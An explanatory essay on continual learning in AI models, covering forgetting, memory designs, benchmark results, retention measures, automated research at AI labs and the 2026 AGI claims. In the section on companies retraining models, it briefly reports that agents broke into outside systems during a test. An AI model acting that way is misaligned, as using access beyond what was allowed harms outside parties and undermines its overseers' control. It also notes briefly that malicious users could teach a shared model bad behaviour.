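Suppose both parameters are 5, so the network correctly predicts 10 days for heavy parcels going abroad. Its developer then trains it on light parcels going abroad, which take 2 days. Because these parcels are light, *b* has no effect on the prediction, so training changes only *a*, from 5 to 2. The network now gets light parcels right but predicts 7 days for heavy ones instead of 10.

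The network could have stored both facts, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8. It lost the first because the new training didn't change *b*. A language model has billions of parameters, and changing any of them may affect many answers, so developers can't easily tell which answers an update will make worse. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

Developers could prevent forgetting by never changing the parameters, but then the network would learn nothing new. This is the trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (being able to acquire new ones). *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (2020) compares several methods on a sequence of six tasks, using networks much smaller than today's language models.

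| Method | Average accuracy at the end | Average loss through forgetting | Memory used, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one network on each task in turn | 18% | 31 points | 1 |
| Do the same, but resist changes to important parameters | 43% | 14 points | 13 |
| Freeze the shared network and add a new output layer for each task | 45% | 0 | 1 |
| Train a separate network for each task | 57% | 0 | 6 |

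The frozen network forgot nothing, but it reached only 39% on the last task, compared with 60% for a separate network. Separate networks did best overall, but they required storing six networks, and nothing learned on one task could help with another.

Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, without anyone freezing them. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports a severe loss over thousands of image-recognition tasks. *Local Redundancy* (2026) proposes measuring how well a network can still fit randomly assigned labels, which it can do only by memorizing them. Over thousands of tasks, this measure predicted accuracy on later tasks better than several older measures. A system that has learned a great deal may therefore be worse at learning the next thing, which would count against the idea that earlier learning always helps later learning.

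### Updating the parameters safely

One way to reduce forgetting is replay, in which developers store some old examples and mix them with the new ones. If the delivery network trained on both kinds of parcel, it would arrive at a = 2 and b = 8. However, a company may not have permission to store some examples, such as its customers' conversations.

*Forget Forgetting* (2025) found that networks that kept a large store of old images to replay during training remembered earlier tasks better but became worse at learning new ones. The paper suggests that when most of the training material stays the same, the network mainly reuses what it has already learned.

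Another method records which parameters matter for old tasks and penalizes changes to them. If the penalty on moving *a* counts as much as the error on light parcels, *a* settles at 3.5, halfway between 5 and 2. The network then predicts 3.5 days for light parcels and 8.5 for heavy ones, so it learns only part of the new fact and forgets part of the old one.

Developers can also keep the original parameters fixed and train a small added module. For the delivery network, the module could subtract 3 days from the prediction for light parcels. This preserves the old answers, but the system needs a way to decide when to use the module. With hundreds of modules, that choice may be hard, and learning a skill in one module may not improve the skills in others.

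In *Agent-Dice*, Wu, Lou and colleagues study agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. They try to combine updates from different tasks by separating shared knowledge from conflicting knowledge. But keeping a language model up to date remains difficult. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* tests models on recent news, changes to programming tools and users' changing preferences, and finds systematic failures whether the models learn through further training or by looking up stored material.

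### Memory inside the network

Some networks have parameters that keep changing as the network reads. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) adds such parameters to a transformer. One version uses a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Another makes small training updates during the sequence. The network stores information by changing the strength of its connections as it reads, without a developer retraining it.

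On a test of copying earlier items, recall was 74.5% with the internal training updates, 72.7% with the Hebbian rule and 72.1% with neither. These are averages over three runs, and the ordinary transformer's results varied between runs by about as much as the largest difference between the averages. The experiments tested memory only within a single sequence, so they are not evidence that such a network could remember a customer's instructions a week later.

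### Notes and retrieval outside the model

Most agents with lasting memory keep it outside the model. After a task, the agent saves a log, a summary, a rule or code. Before a later task, software finds the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. The model's parameters stay frozen, so new entries can't overwrite anything stored in them.

The stored material can still deteriorate. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that an agent's working state keeps changing after release as the agent compresses its history, searches a growing store and revises facts. A summary might leave out that a customer is allergic to nuts, or a search might find the customer's old address.

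*PRO-LONG* keeps a complete log of what an agent saw, did and achieved, rather than a summary that loses information. The agent searches the log by writing code. The log preserves the evidence, but the agent still has to find the relevant part and work out what it means.

Advice that is correct for one task can also do harm in another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents repair code over 12 rounds and save useful instructions. When the agents retrieved only instructions from the same family of tasks, average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further comparisons, this targeted memory beat a shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055. The shared memory was therefore about 0.008 worse than no updates.

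Other tests are more favourable to shared notes. *SCLATE* (2026) compared memory set-ups across ten models over 346 rounds of work, and every set-up beat having no memory for all ten models. But adding a separate memory system to the notes that an agent's own software already kept lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

Good recall also doesn't show that an agent can use what it remembers. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (2026) observes that memory systems score almost perfectly on questions about past conversations, but that it is unclear how much this helps agents complete tasks. For example, an agent might correctly answer that a client wants invoices in euros and then send one in dollars.

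### Separating what a system learned from what it could already do

An evaluator can test whether experience helped a system by giving it the same problems with and without that experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this with six sequences of related problems. It is different from CL-bench, which measures learning from material in a single prompt.

| Sequence | Number of problems | What a system can learn |
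|---|---|---|
| Fix a series of faults in one program | 19 | How the program's code is organized |
| Monitor radio signals | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones |
| Estimate patients' survival in medical studies | 20 | Patterns that hold across studies |
| Answer questions from an unfamiliar database | 40 | How the database names and stores things |
| Play poker against one opponent | 120 | The opponent's weaknesses |
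| Forecast furniture sales | 12 | How sales grow at each store |

Asawa and colleagues designed the problems so that general knowledge would not be enough. The database, for example, has obscure column names and stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system learned becomes wrong. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the problems were realistic and that experience should help.

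The basic measure is

gain = reward with experience − reward without experience

The reward for the database problems is the share of a 15-query budget that the system saves. If it needs 9 queries without experience and 6 with it, its reward rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a gain of 0.2. To compare different sequences, Asawa and colleagues use a normalized gain like the one for pupils, which divides the gain by the largest possible gain. With a maximum reward of 1, the largest possible gain here would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the normalized gain would be 0.2/0.6, or 33%.

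In the original results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole conversation kept in the prompt had the highest normalized gain, 25.4%. The benchmark's website, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, has since published slightly different figures. The table shows eight of the twelve systems listed there. Reward is relative to a fixed baseline, GPT-5.4 without experience, while gain is relative to each system's own performance without experience.

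| What the system keeps | Model | Normalized reward | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 24.1% |
| Conversation, shortened when it gets too long (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 24.1% |
| Facts it extracts and looks up later (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 14.8% | 22.4% |
| Whole conversation | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.3% | 19.5% |
| Whole conversation | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% |
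| Notes it rewrites as it works | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| Notes it rewrites as it works | GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 15.6% |
| A playbook it updates after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 7.7% |

Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the conversation worked better than special memory systems. The newer figures only partly support this. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 has a larger gain than keeping the whole conversation but a lower reward, so it started from a lower baseline. The gain shows how much a system learns, but the reward is more useful for choosing a system for the job.

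Gains varied a lot between sequences. Sonnet improved clearly at forecasting sales and monitoring radio signals, but hardly at all at poker, fixing faults or estimating survival. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep relying on wrong early conclusions despite feedback. They also found that more expensive methods didn't necessarily produce larger gains. A full run with ACE cost about $63. One with Gemini 3 Flash, which kept the whole conversation, cost about $7.60 and produced twice the gain (15.5%).

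The benchmark also tries to separate stability from plasticity. When conditions change, a system faces the first new problem with only experience from the earlier conditions, so Asawa and colleagues use the gain on that problem to measure stability. They use the gain on later problems under the new conditions to measure plasticity. Sonnet was most stable when it rewrote its notes, but it adapted better to new conditions when it kept the conversation. GPT-5.4 with the whole conversation had almost no stability, so most of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

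These scores don't yet measure how close a system is to adult human performance, because researchers are still collecting human results for some of the tasks. The listed systems also use models older than GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark allows systems that learn by updating their parameters, but so far it has tested only frozen models with their history in context or in stored files.

### Why the order of tasks matters

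A system can reuse its experience only if later tasks have something in common with earlier ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares two kinds of task sequence. In a compositional stream, solutions, evidence or methods from earlier tasks are useful in later ones. For instance, an agent might write a function that sorts dates and later need it in a booking program. A naive stream has no planned connections between tasks. Learning is again measured as a difference, here between agents with memory and one without.

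The table compares seven memory designs with ReAct on coding tasks. ReAct is an agent that carries nothing from one task to the next, and it scores 44.8% in both kinds of stream. The table is based on Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a listing of AgentCL results.

| Memory design | Change in compositional stream (points) | Change in naive stream (points) |
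|---|---|---|
| MemProbe | +21.9 | −1.7 |
| ExpRAG | +17.7 | −5.2 |
| ReMem | +13.5 | −3.1 |
| DC-RS | +3.8 | −9.4 |
| LangMem | −0.4 | −5.2 |
| Mem0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| AWM | −5.2 | −0.3 |

Four memory designs helped when the tasks were related, but none did when the connections between tasks were left to chance. MemProbe, Shu and colleagues' own design, stores past interactions, insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experiences. It had by far the best result on the related tasks but did slightly worse than no memory on the others, even though the kind of memory and the kind of work were the same.

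Memory can help even in a naive stream. In Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream*, which covers simulated science tasks, MemProbe succeeds 66.7% of the time and ReAct 64.4%. Still, an evaluator could make the same agent look like a good or a poor learner by choosing how closely its tasks are related, so a continual learning score needs to be reported with that degree of relatedness.

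*SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a test for coding agents, also distinguishes forward transfer, the effect of earlier learning on later tasks, from backward transfer, the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. An agent that learns a new programming language quickly but starts making mistakes in the old one has good forward transfer and bad backward transfer. Evaluators will miss those mistakes unless they retest the agent on the old language.

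### Reynolds's retention index

Reynolds proposes a more direct measure of whether a system keeps what someone teaches it. The evaluator teaches an item, tests it immediately, and tests it again after 24, 72 and 168 hours. Each later test takes place in a new session without tools or the earlier conversation. For one item, the index is

retention = average over the delays of min(1, later score / score when taught)

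The evaluator then averages over all items. Capping the ratio at 1 prevents a lucky result on a later test from counting as more than full retention.

Suppose a system scores 0.8 on a bookkeeping rule when taught, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at the three delays. It keeps 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 of its original score, so its retention is 0.5. Reynolds suggests people might keep 85% after a day and 70% after a week on comparable tasks, but offers those figures only as a rough guide.

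Systems that forget in different ways can get the same average. A system that scored 0.4 at all three delays would also get 0.5, although its memory would be stable after the initial drop. The index also doesn't measure how much a system learned in the first place. A system that scored only 0.2 when taught and 0.2 at every delay would get a perfect 1.

A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't subtract what the system already knew. If it would have scored 0.2 on the bookkeeping rule before the lesson, then teaching added 0.6 points, of which 0.4, 0.2 and 0 remained at the three delays. It kept a third of what it learned, not half. An evaluator could correct for this by testing before the lesson and using

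(later score − score before teaching) / (score when taught − score before teaching)

Reynolds tries to account for prior knowledge by excluding items with a baseline accuracy below 0.1 or above 0.95. But if "baseline" means the score before teaching, the lower limit removes facts that are entirely new to the system, which are the best test of learning. If it means the score just after teaching, the upper limit removes everything the system learned perfectly. Subtracting the earlier score would avoid both problems, as long as the lesson made enough difference to measure.

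A delay alone is also a weaker test of memory for a machine than for a person, because stored text and frozen parameters don't change over time. Networks forget mainly when they learn something else. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) found that even small language models were probably much better than people at recognizing material after a few exposures, and identified retention as their main difficulty. A useful test would therefore teach other material during the delay, especially material that is easy to confuse with the first lesson.

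*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a higher standard for continual learning. A gain must survive both delay and interference, and the system must be able to revise what it learned when the world changes and use it beyond the episodes it remembers. If a supplier moves, a system that perfectly retains the old address has failed by this standard, even though that retention would raise its score on Reynolds's index.

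### Whether notes count as long-term memory

A system's score for long-term storage depends heavily on whether evaluators let it use its notes. Hendrycks and colleagues think long contexts and retrieval from outside sources can mask the lack of a real long-term memory. On this view, looking up yesterday's conversation helps an assistant, but the model itself has retained nothing.

Reynolds proposes testing systems with such aids weakened and then removed. He describes two imaginary systems that both score 80% on retrieval with everything switched on. The first falls to 45% with a shorter context and 20% with none, so he says its original score measured the aid. The second uses an external database and falls to 70% when the database is partly corrupted and 65% when it is switched off, so he counts the database as a real extension of the system's abilities. As a rule of thumb, he accepts losses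 of less than 20 points at each step, and he wants official scores to come from the tests with weakened aids or none.

The obvious reply is that people rely on notebooks too. An accountant who looks up a client's tax number isn't thought to have a memory problem, and nobody makes her do a year's accounts without her files. Reynolds agrees that tools make people more capable, but points out that people can still function without them. If the accountant lost her files, she would still remember most of her clients and roughly what each one needs, whereas a model with frozen parameters would retain nothing about them without its tools.

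That difference is real, but it makes the full removal test uninformative for comparing current products. Any model with frozen parameters scores zero on new material once the evaluator removes every record of it, however good its notes were. We can predict this result from how the system works, without a week of testing.

The choice can change a published score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) divides the storage score into associative memory (40%), meaningful memory (30%) and verbatim memory (30%), and gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for all three. The table shows what might happen if GPT-5 kept notes, using invented results for the notes and leaving everything else about the model the same.

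| What the evaluator allows | Storage points out of 10 | AGI score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 0 | 57% |
| Notes that are enough for verbatim and meaningful memory | 6 | 63% |
| Notes that are enough for all three kinds | 10 | 67% |

If storage and reasoning each have a weight of 25%, the same decision could move the total by as much as 25 points. People who argue about the right weight for storage may therefore disagree more about what counts as storage than about the weight.

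Whether a test of continual learning should let an AI use notes seems to depend on the test's purpose. A firm that employs an AI bookkeeper cares whether it remembers the clients, not where it stores the information. For that firm, a fair test covers the product as delivered, including any notes the AI writes and finds for itself. If an employee has to paste in the right notes each morning, the employee is doing part of the remembering. A researcher who wants to know whether the model's own abilities have grown needs to test it without notes.

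Evaluators should test more than recall, even when a system can keep notes. Suppose the firm corrects the bookkeeper for treating a repair as an investment. A system with good notes can repeat the correction the next day, but a more useful test is whether it treats a different repair correctly a month later, after a hundred unrelated jobs. If it does, the result would be hard to dismiss merely because the lesson was stored in a file.

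An evaluator could report both results. If a system scores 8 for storage with its notes and 0 without them, a buyer can see that it remembers well in normal use but depends completely on those notes, which an average of 4 would not show.

### Whether retention broadens ability

A system must retain something to build on experience, but the case for giving continual learning extra weight also depends on retention leading to other abilities. The evidence that it does would be stronger if experience with one kind of work made a system better at other kinds, or quicker to learn them.

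There is fairly good evidence that stored experience helps an agent with new tasks similar to those it has already done. *MIRIX-2.0* (2026) describes an agent that built up its memory on about 40 tasks, either household chores in a text-based simulation or purchases in a simulated shop, and then used that memory unchanged on new tasks of the same kind. It scored 7.0 and 7.5 points higher than an agent without memory, though the gains varied across types of task. In the shop, it took slightly more steps (8.2 compared with 7.9), so its experience didn't make it faster.

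*AdMem* (2026) similarly found that long-term memory helped agents when similar situations recurred, and noted that material from other tasks can cause more confusion than it prevents. This fits the AgentCL results, in which Shu and colleagues report limited gains, and sometimes harm, on naive streams and held-out tasks, where a broader ability should have appeared.

Some studies do find that agents improve at tasks they haven't practised. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), agents practised basic tasks and then tried longer ones that combined three to six simple actions. The benefit of practice shrank at first as the tasks got longer, then levelled off at around 30%, even when agents without practice could barely do the tasks. Combining old skills in new ways is valuable, and it is how a person who can chop, fry and boil learns to cook a meal. But the agents had practised relevant skills, so their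 success doesn't show that they would learn unrelated ones more easily.

An earlier agent, *CLIN* (2023), kept written lessons from simulated science experiments. These lessons improved its performance by 13 points on its first attempt at a new task, and further notes on that task added another 7. In a new environment, the earlier lessons added 4 points and further notes added 17. The new tasks were in the same simulated world, where general lessons about finding and using equipment would often apply.

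*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests transfer in machine-learning research, where agents propose ideas, edit and run code, and choose a final solution within a fixed budget. It measures how experience carried over from earlier tasks affects where an agent starts, what it explores and how good its final result is.

Notes from earlier tasks could improve an agent's research even if it had learned nothing from those particular tasks, because any sensible notes might remind it to work carefully. An evaluator could check by giving notes from unrelated work to a second copy of the agent. If both copies improved equally, the content of the earlier experience would probably not explain the gain.

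In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), agents revise a collection of skills as they work through 100 related subtasks in each of five fields. The paper compares this with doing each subtask independently, and reports that stronger models benefit more reliably from keeping skills than weaker ones do. If so, the ability to benefit from experience depends partly on existing competence, as it may in people. A system that retained everything with little understanding might fill its collection with bad advice.

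Evaluators also cannot assume that improvements add up. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) object in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that most studies improve an agent once, against a fixed test, which is not the case that matters for agents in use. An agent in use may be changed many times, and each change could break something that already worked. New gains can build on earlier ones only if the agent keeps the earlier ones. Even then, steady progress at the same work would not show that retention produces new kinds of ability.

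The published tests may also be too short to show whether retention broadens ability. Continual Learning Bench has between 12 and 120 problems in a sequence, while a trainee accountant may need years before her experience helps her run a business. The more ambitious *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) arranges tasks in levels that an agent must pass in order, and tests five forms of knowledge that agents can carry to higher levels. A very capable agent might pass several levels without learning anything, so researchers would still need to compare it with a copy that starts each level without experience from earlier ones.

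A developer could test the stronger claim with two copies of the same system. Both would do bookkeeping for six months, but only one would retain what it learned. The developer would then teach both copies payroll, which resembles bookkeeping, and Korean, which doesn't, and count the lessons each needed. If the copy that retained its bookkeeping experience learned only payroll faster, that experience would have given it more of the same skill. If it also learned Korean faster, and careful habits or better notes alone could not explain the difference, retention would have made it a better learner.

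## What models with frozen parameters can do

Models that can't change their parameters in use already solve research-level mathematics problems and do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. If general competence depended on retaining new lessons, these models should do badly at such long and difficult work. Supporters of accumulated competence can therefore argue that stored skill, plus whatever a model learns from its prompt, is nearly enough for general competence.

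### Long tasks and hard problems

METR, a research organization, measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. METR described the result as near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, so the true figure may be much higher.

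A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of all 16-hour tasks. If it were equally likely to go wrong in every hour's worth of work, it would finish 84% of four-hour tasks and 18% of 40-hour ones. A user who needed it to succeed four times out of five would have to limit it to tasks of about five hours or less. These figures are rough, because models sometimes notice their mistakes and recover.

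On a task that would take a person two working days, an agent usually has to learn something along the way, such as how an unfamiliar program is organized. The time horizon is therefore some evidence of learning within a context. But an agent that already knew hundreds of similar programs could get the same score while learning little. The score also doesn't show whether the agent would be faster at a second task on the same program.

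FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of original mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it. If the problems were not in its training data, the model had to reason to find the answers. It also needed extensive mathematical knowledge, since even a clever person would need years of study to understand the questions. The score is therefore good evidence that the model can reason with stored knowledge, but not that it can retain new information, because a model can solve each problem without remembering the previous one.

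In the same list of results, Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, but few people would find the mathematics easier than the software. As with chess in Chollet's argument, success at the mathematics is weaker evidence that a model can learn an office job than that a person can.

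### Research inside the laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.

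Running time measures how much agents are used rather than what they achieve, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea still adds a full workday to the total. The number of experiments per researcher was also higher than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had grown too.

Over six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. Hypothetically, if agents had succeeded at 80% of such tasks and needed help with half of those, they would have completed only 40% on their own. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

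OpenAI's figure doesn't separate the reasons a researcher might intervene. She may have corrected a mistake in the agent's reasoning, or told it that a colleague had replaced the dataset that morning, which it could not have known. She may also have repeated something she had explained the day before. Only the last case is clearly a failure of retention, so counting repeated corrections would show much more about how far the lack of continual learning holds agents back.

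The economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. He told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that it succeeded but that he had to supervise it for three hours. This is one person's experience with a model older than Astra, but it shows how a completed task can hide the human work that went into it.

Anthropic rates research tasks on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, or "leads", a model does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude reached this level for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or higher, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on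 internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's warning that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

Claude went from leading almost none of its work to leading a quarter of it in six months. But Claude is a series of models, and Anthropic released new ones during those months. Better models, better tools and employees who had learned to give clearer instructions could all have contributed to the increase. It is impressive evidence of what a developer can achieve by replacing its models, but it doesn't show that any one model learned from experience, as the same increase would for a trainee.

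### Whether six months on the job can fit in a prompt

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that in June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem". Sutskever agreed when they spoke later that year. Their case draws on how people become good at their jobs. In his later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel repeats a common view that employees take six months or more to become worth what they cost. By then they have learned details such as which customers complain about everything and which reports nobody reads.

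Patel's essay also includes the counterargument that a model might not need to change its parameters at all if its context were long enough to hold those six months. Transformer reports that the largest contexts hold one to two million tokens, or pieces of words, and that two million is about 25 novels. Over 125 working days, two million tokens is 16,000 a day, or a fifth of a novel. That might be enough for a quiet job done mostly by email, but not for everything an employee reads, hears and sees. Models also tend to do worse with long prompts, so they may not be able to use the material even if it fits.

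However, a model doesn't have to keep everything. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Ben Thompson asks whether AGI will require a model that learns continuously. Brockman calls it a detail whether memory must be in the parameters. He cares about whether a system "can learn from you" and adapt to what its user needs. He says that two years earlier people would have insisted on very long contexts, but that a shorter context with a scratchpad for notes "just goes unreasonably far".

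Patel now thinks that even good learning within a context would not be enough. He complains that a model could gain years of valuable experience with its users and lose all of it unless the lessons reached its parameters. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for users, and says almost none of that work improves the models. He compares the models to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies but has never been allowed an internship.

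Patel's other argument is that some skills can't be practised in advance. Nobody can rerun the 1948 Senate race in Texas a thousand times to see which speeches won votes. To learn politics or business, a system would have to learn a lot from a small amount of messy experience. This seems right for skills that depend on how particular people react, but it doesn't show that the learning must take place in the parameters. To support that claim, Patel points out that people compress what they learn, which helps them generalize. A system that rewrote its notes into general rules would be doing something similar.

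Rich Sutton objects to the term "continual learning". "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's interview, because people act and learn all the time and have no separate phase for learning. He expects machines to need to do the same because of what he and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, call the big world hypothesis. The world, they argue, is so much more complicated than any agent that the agent's picture of it can only be approximate and must keep changing as circumstances do. If they are right, adding more knowledge before release will never remove the need to learn afterwards. But the hypothesis doesn't determine how often a system must learn. Retraining every few months might be enough for tax law but far too slow for tracking a shop's stock levels.

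Others expect the problem to go away. In August 2025, Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, his colleague at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In September 2026, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* still listed learning as a weakness of current models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that larger systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models could transform the world even if they never learned continually.

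These claims have different consequences for an AGI score. Amodei's is about how hard continual learning will be to build, but an ability can be easy to build and still be essential. If Lambert is right, future models will pass tests of retention and get whatever points those tests carry. Mowshowitz may well be right about the effects of language models, but Patel could agree and still deny that the models are generally intelligent, since a technology doesn't have to be general to change the world.

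Brockman's account of Astra complicates the case for notes. During 2026, OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions that showed its models the right way to do things at the company. A number of these instructions made Astra's results worse, because the new model could find better methods by itself. Releasing better models every few months may therefore make some accumulated advice obsolete. This applies mainly to advice on how to work, because a better model still can't guess facts such as which supplier has gone bankrupt.

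### What copying changes

A developer can train a skill once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas every surgeon has to learn surgery from the beginning. Patel says that models in training learn about a millionth as efficiently as people, but he also presents the case that this hardly matters when the same training serves billions of sessions.

The comparison is easier to see if one divides a job into a general part, which is the same everywhere, and a local part, which each workplace has to teach. For N workplaces, the experience needed is

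people: N × (G + L)

copies of a model: M × G + N × L

G and L are the hours of experience a person needs to learn the general and local parts, and M is how many times as much experience a model needs in training. The table uses Patel's figure of a million for M and invented values of 1,000 hours for G and 100 hours for L. It assumes a copy learns the local part as efficiently as a person does.

| Number of workplaces | Hours per workplace, people | Hours per workplace, copies of a model |
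|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000,100 |
| 1 million | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 100 million | 1,100 | 110 |

If a model is used in only a few workplaces, its inefficient training is very wasteful. Spread across 100 million workplaces, the training comes to only 10 hours each, which is a strong argument for stored skill. A person who couldn't learn would never become an accountant, but a copy of a model can start work with the accounting skills its developer has already trained into it.

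But copying doesn't reduce the time needed to learn about each workplace. This local learning makes up 9% of a person's total of 1,100 hours, but 91% of the 110 hours for a copy in the last row. The less work it takes a developer to distribute general skill, the larger the share of the total that goes to learning about each workplace. If a copy lost what it had learned about its workplace every month, it would need 1,200 hours of local experience in a year, more than the person's total.

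Local information is often missing from training because it is private or too recent. Patel thinks some of the most valuable lessons appear only after a model's release, including what happens inside the organizations that use it and which mistakes it tends to make there. A developer could collect these lessons for training, but customers may refuse. OpenAI offers some customers a Zero Data Retention option, according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, and it can't later train a model on conversations it didn't keep.

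A model with frozen parameters can still use private information that it can read. Staff at OpenAI report that agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's internal research systems. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The evidence is anecdotal, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it had trained the agents on its own code. But if the agents found the fixes by reading code and error messages, they did something that new employees often find difficult, and they did it without months of experience. Good records can replace some learning on the job, but they don't help with information that nobody wrote down.

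Copying also works for lessons learned after release. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a useful note from one could in principle reach all the others the same day. People can share notes too, but they can't copy a colleague's skill. A shared mistake would spread just as quickly. Transformer gives this as a reason to keep parameters frozen, because malicious users could otherwise teach a model to be racist.

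### A model or a company that keeps retraining it

ChatGPT looks as if it learns because OpenAI keeps replacing the model inside it. People who say that AI systems already learn continually may be thinking of this kind of updating by developers.

If an evaluator scored the whole company, the score for storage would no longer be zero. But OpenAI has always employed people, who can learn almost anything, so by this standard the company was generally intelligent before it had built a language model. The score would reflect the abilities of its staff, who choose the training data, check the results and decide when to release a model. In July 2026, after agents had broken into outside systems during a test, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Models already in use kept their skills, but people had halted part of the process that produces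 better ones.

This objection would weaken if AI took over the retraining. At Anthropic's AL5, a system would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human help. A system that improved itself this way, including by training its own successor, could reasonably be said to learn continually, even if each version had frozen parameters. Raj reports that Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any measured area, so for now a score meant to measure AI alone should exclude the retraining.

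The same problem arises when a developer has several models. Days after the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra helped to formalize and check it. Counting the proof as Astra's achievement would credit it with another model's work. A company looking to buy Astra needs to know what Astra can do, but a government assessing how advanced OpenAI's technology is should count both models.

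### The claims of September 2026

Brockman ended the press briefing for Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, he expected "most people's AGI threshold" to fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

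Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Roytburg points out that in March he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a test he didn't mention in September. Gil Luria, an analyst she interviewed, said that Astra could build one in theory, but that the claim was hypothetical until somebody did it. Huang also has a financial interest in the claim that AGI has arrived, because Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web (2026).

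Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as calling the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which Marcus wrote before Astra's release, gives his own standard as flexibility in the real world. He thinks people confuse this with high test scores.

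Marcus makes this standard concrete with ten tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that Marcus had earlier helped to develop the ten-ability definition, and that several of the new tasks seem to require superintelligence. The second objection is fair for the screenplay, since very few well-educated adults could write one that good. But it doesn't rebut Marcus's complaint that Huang gave no definition at all.

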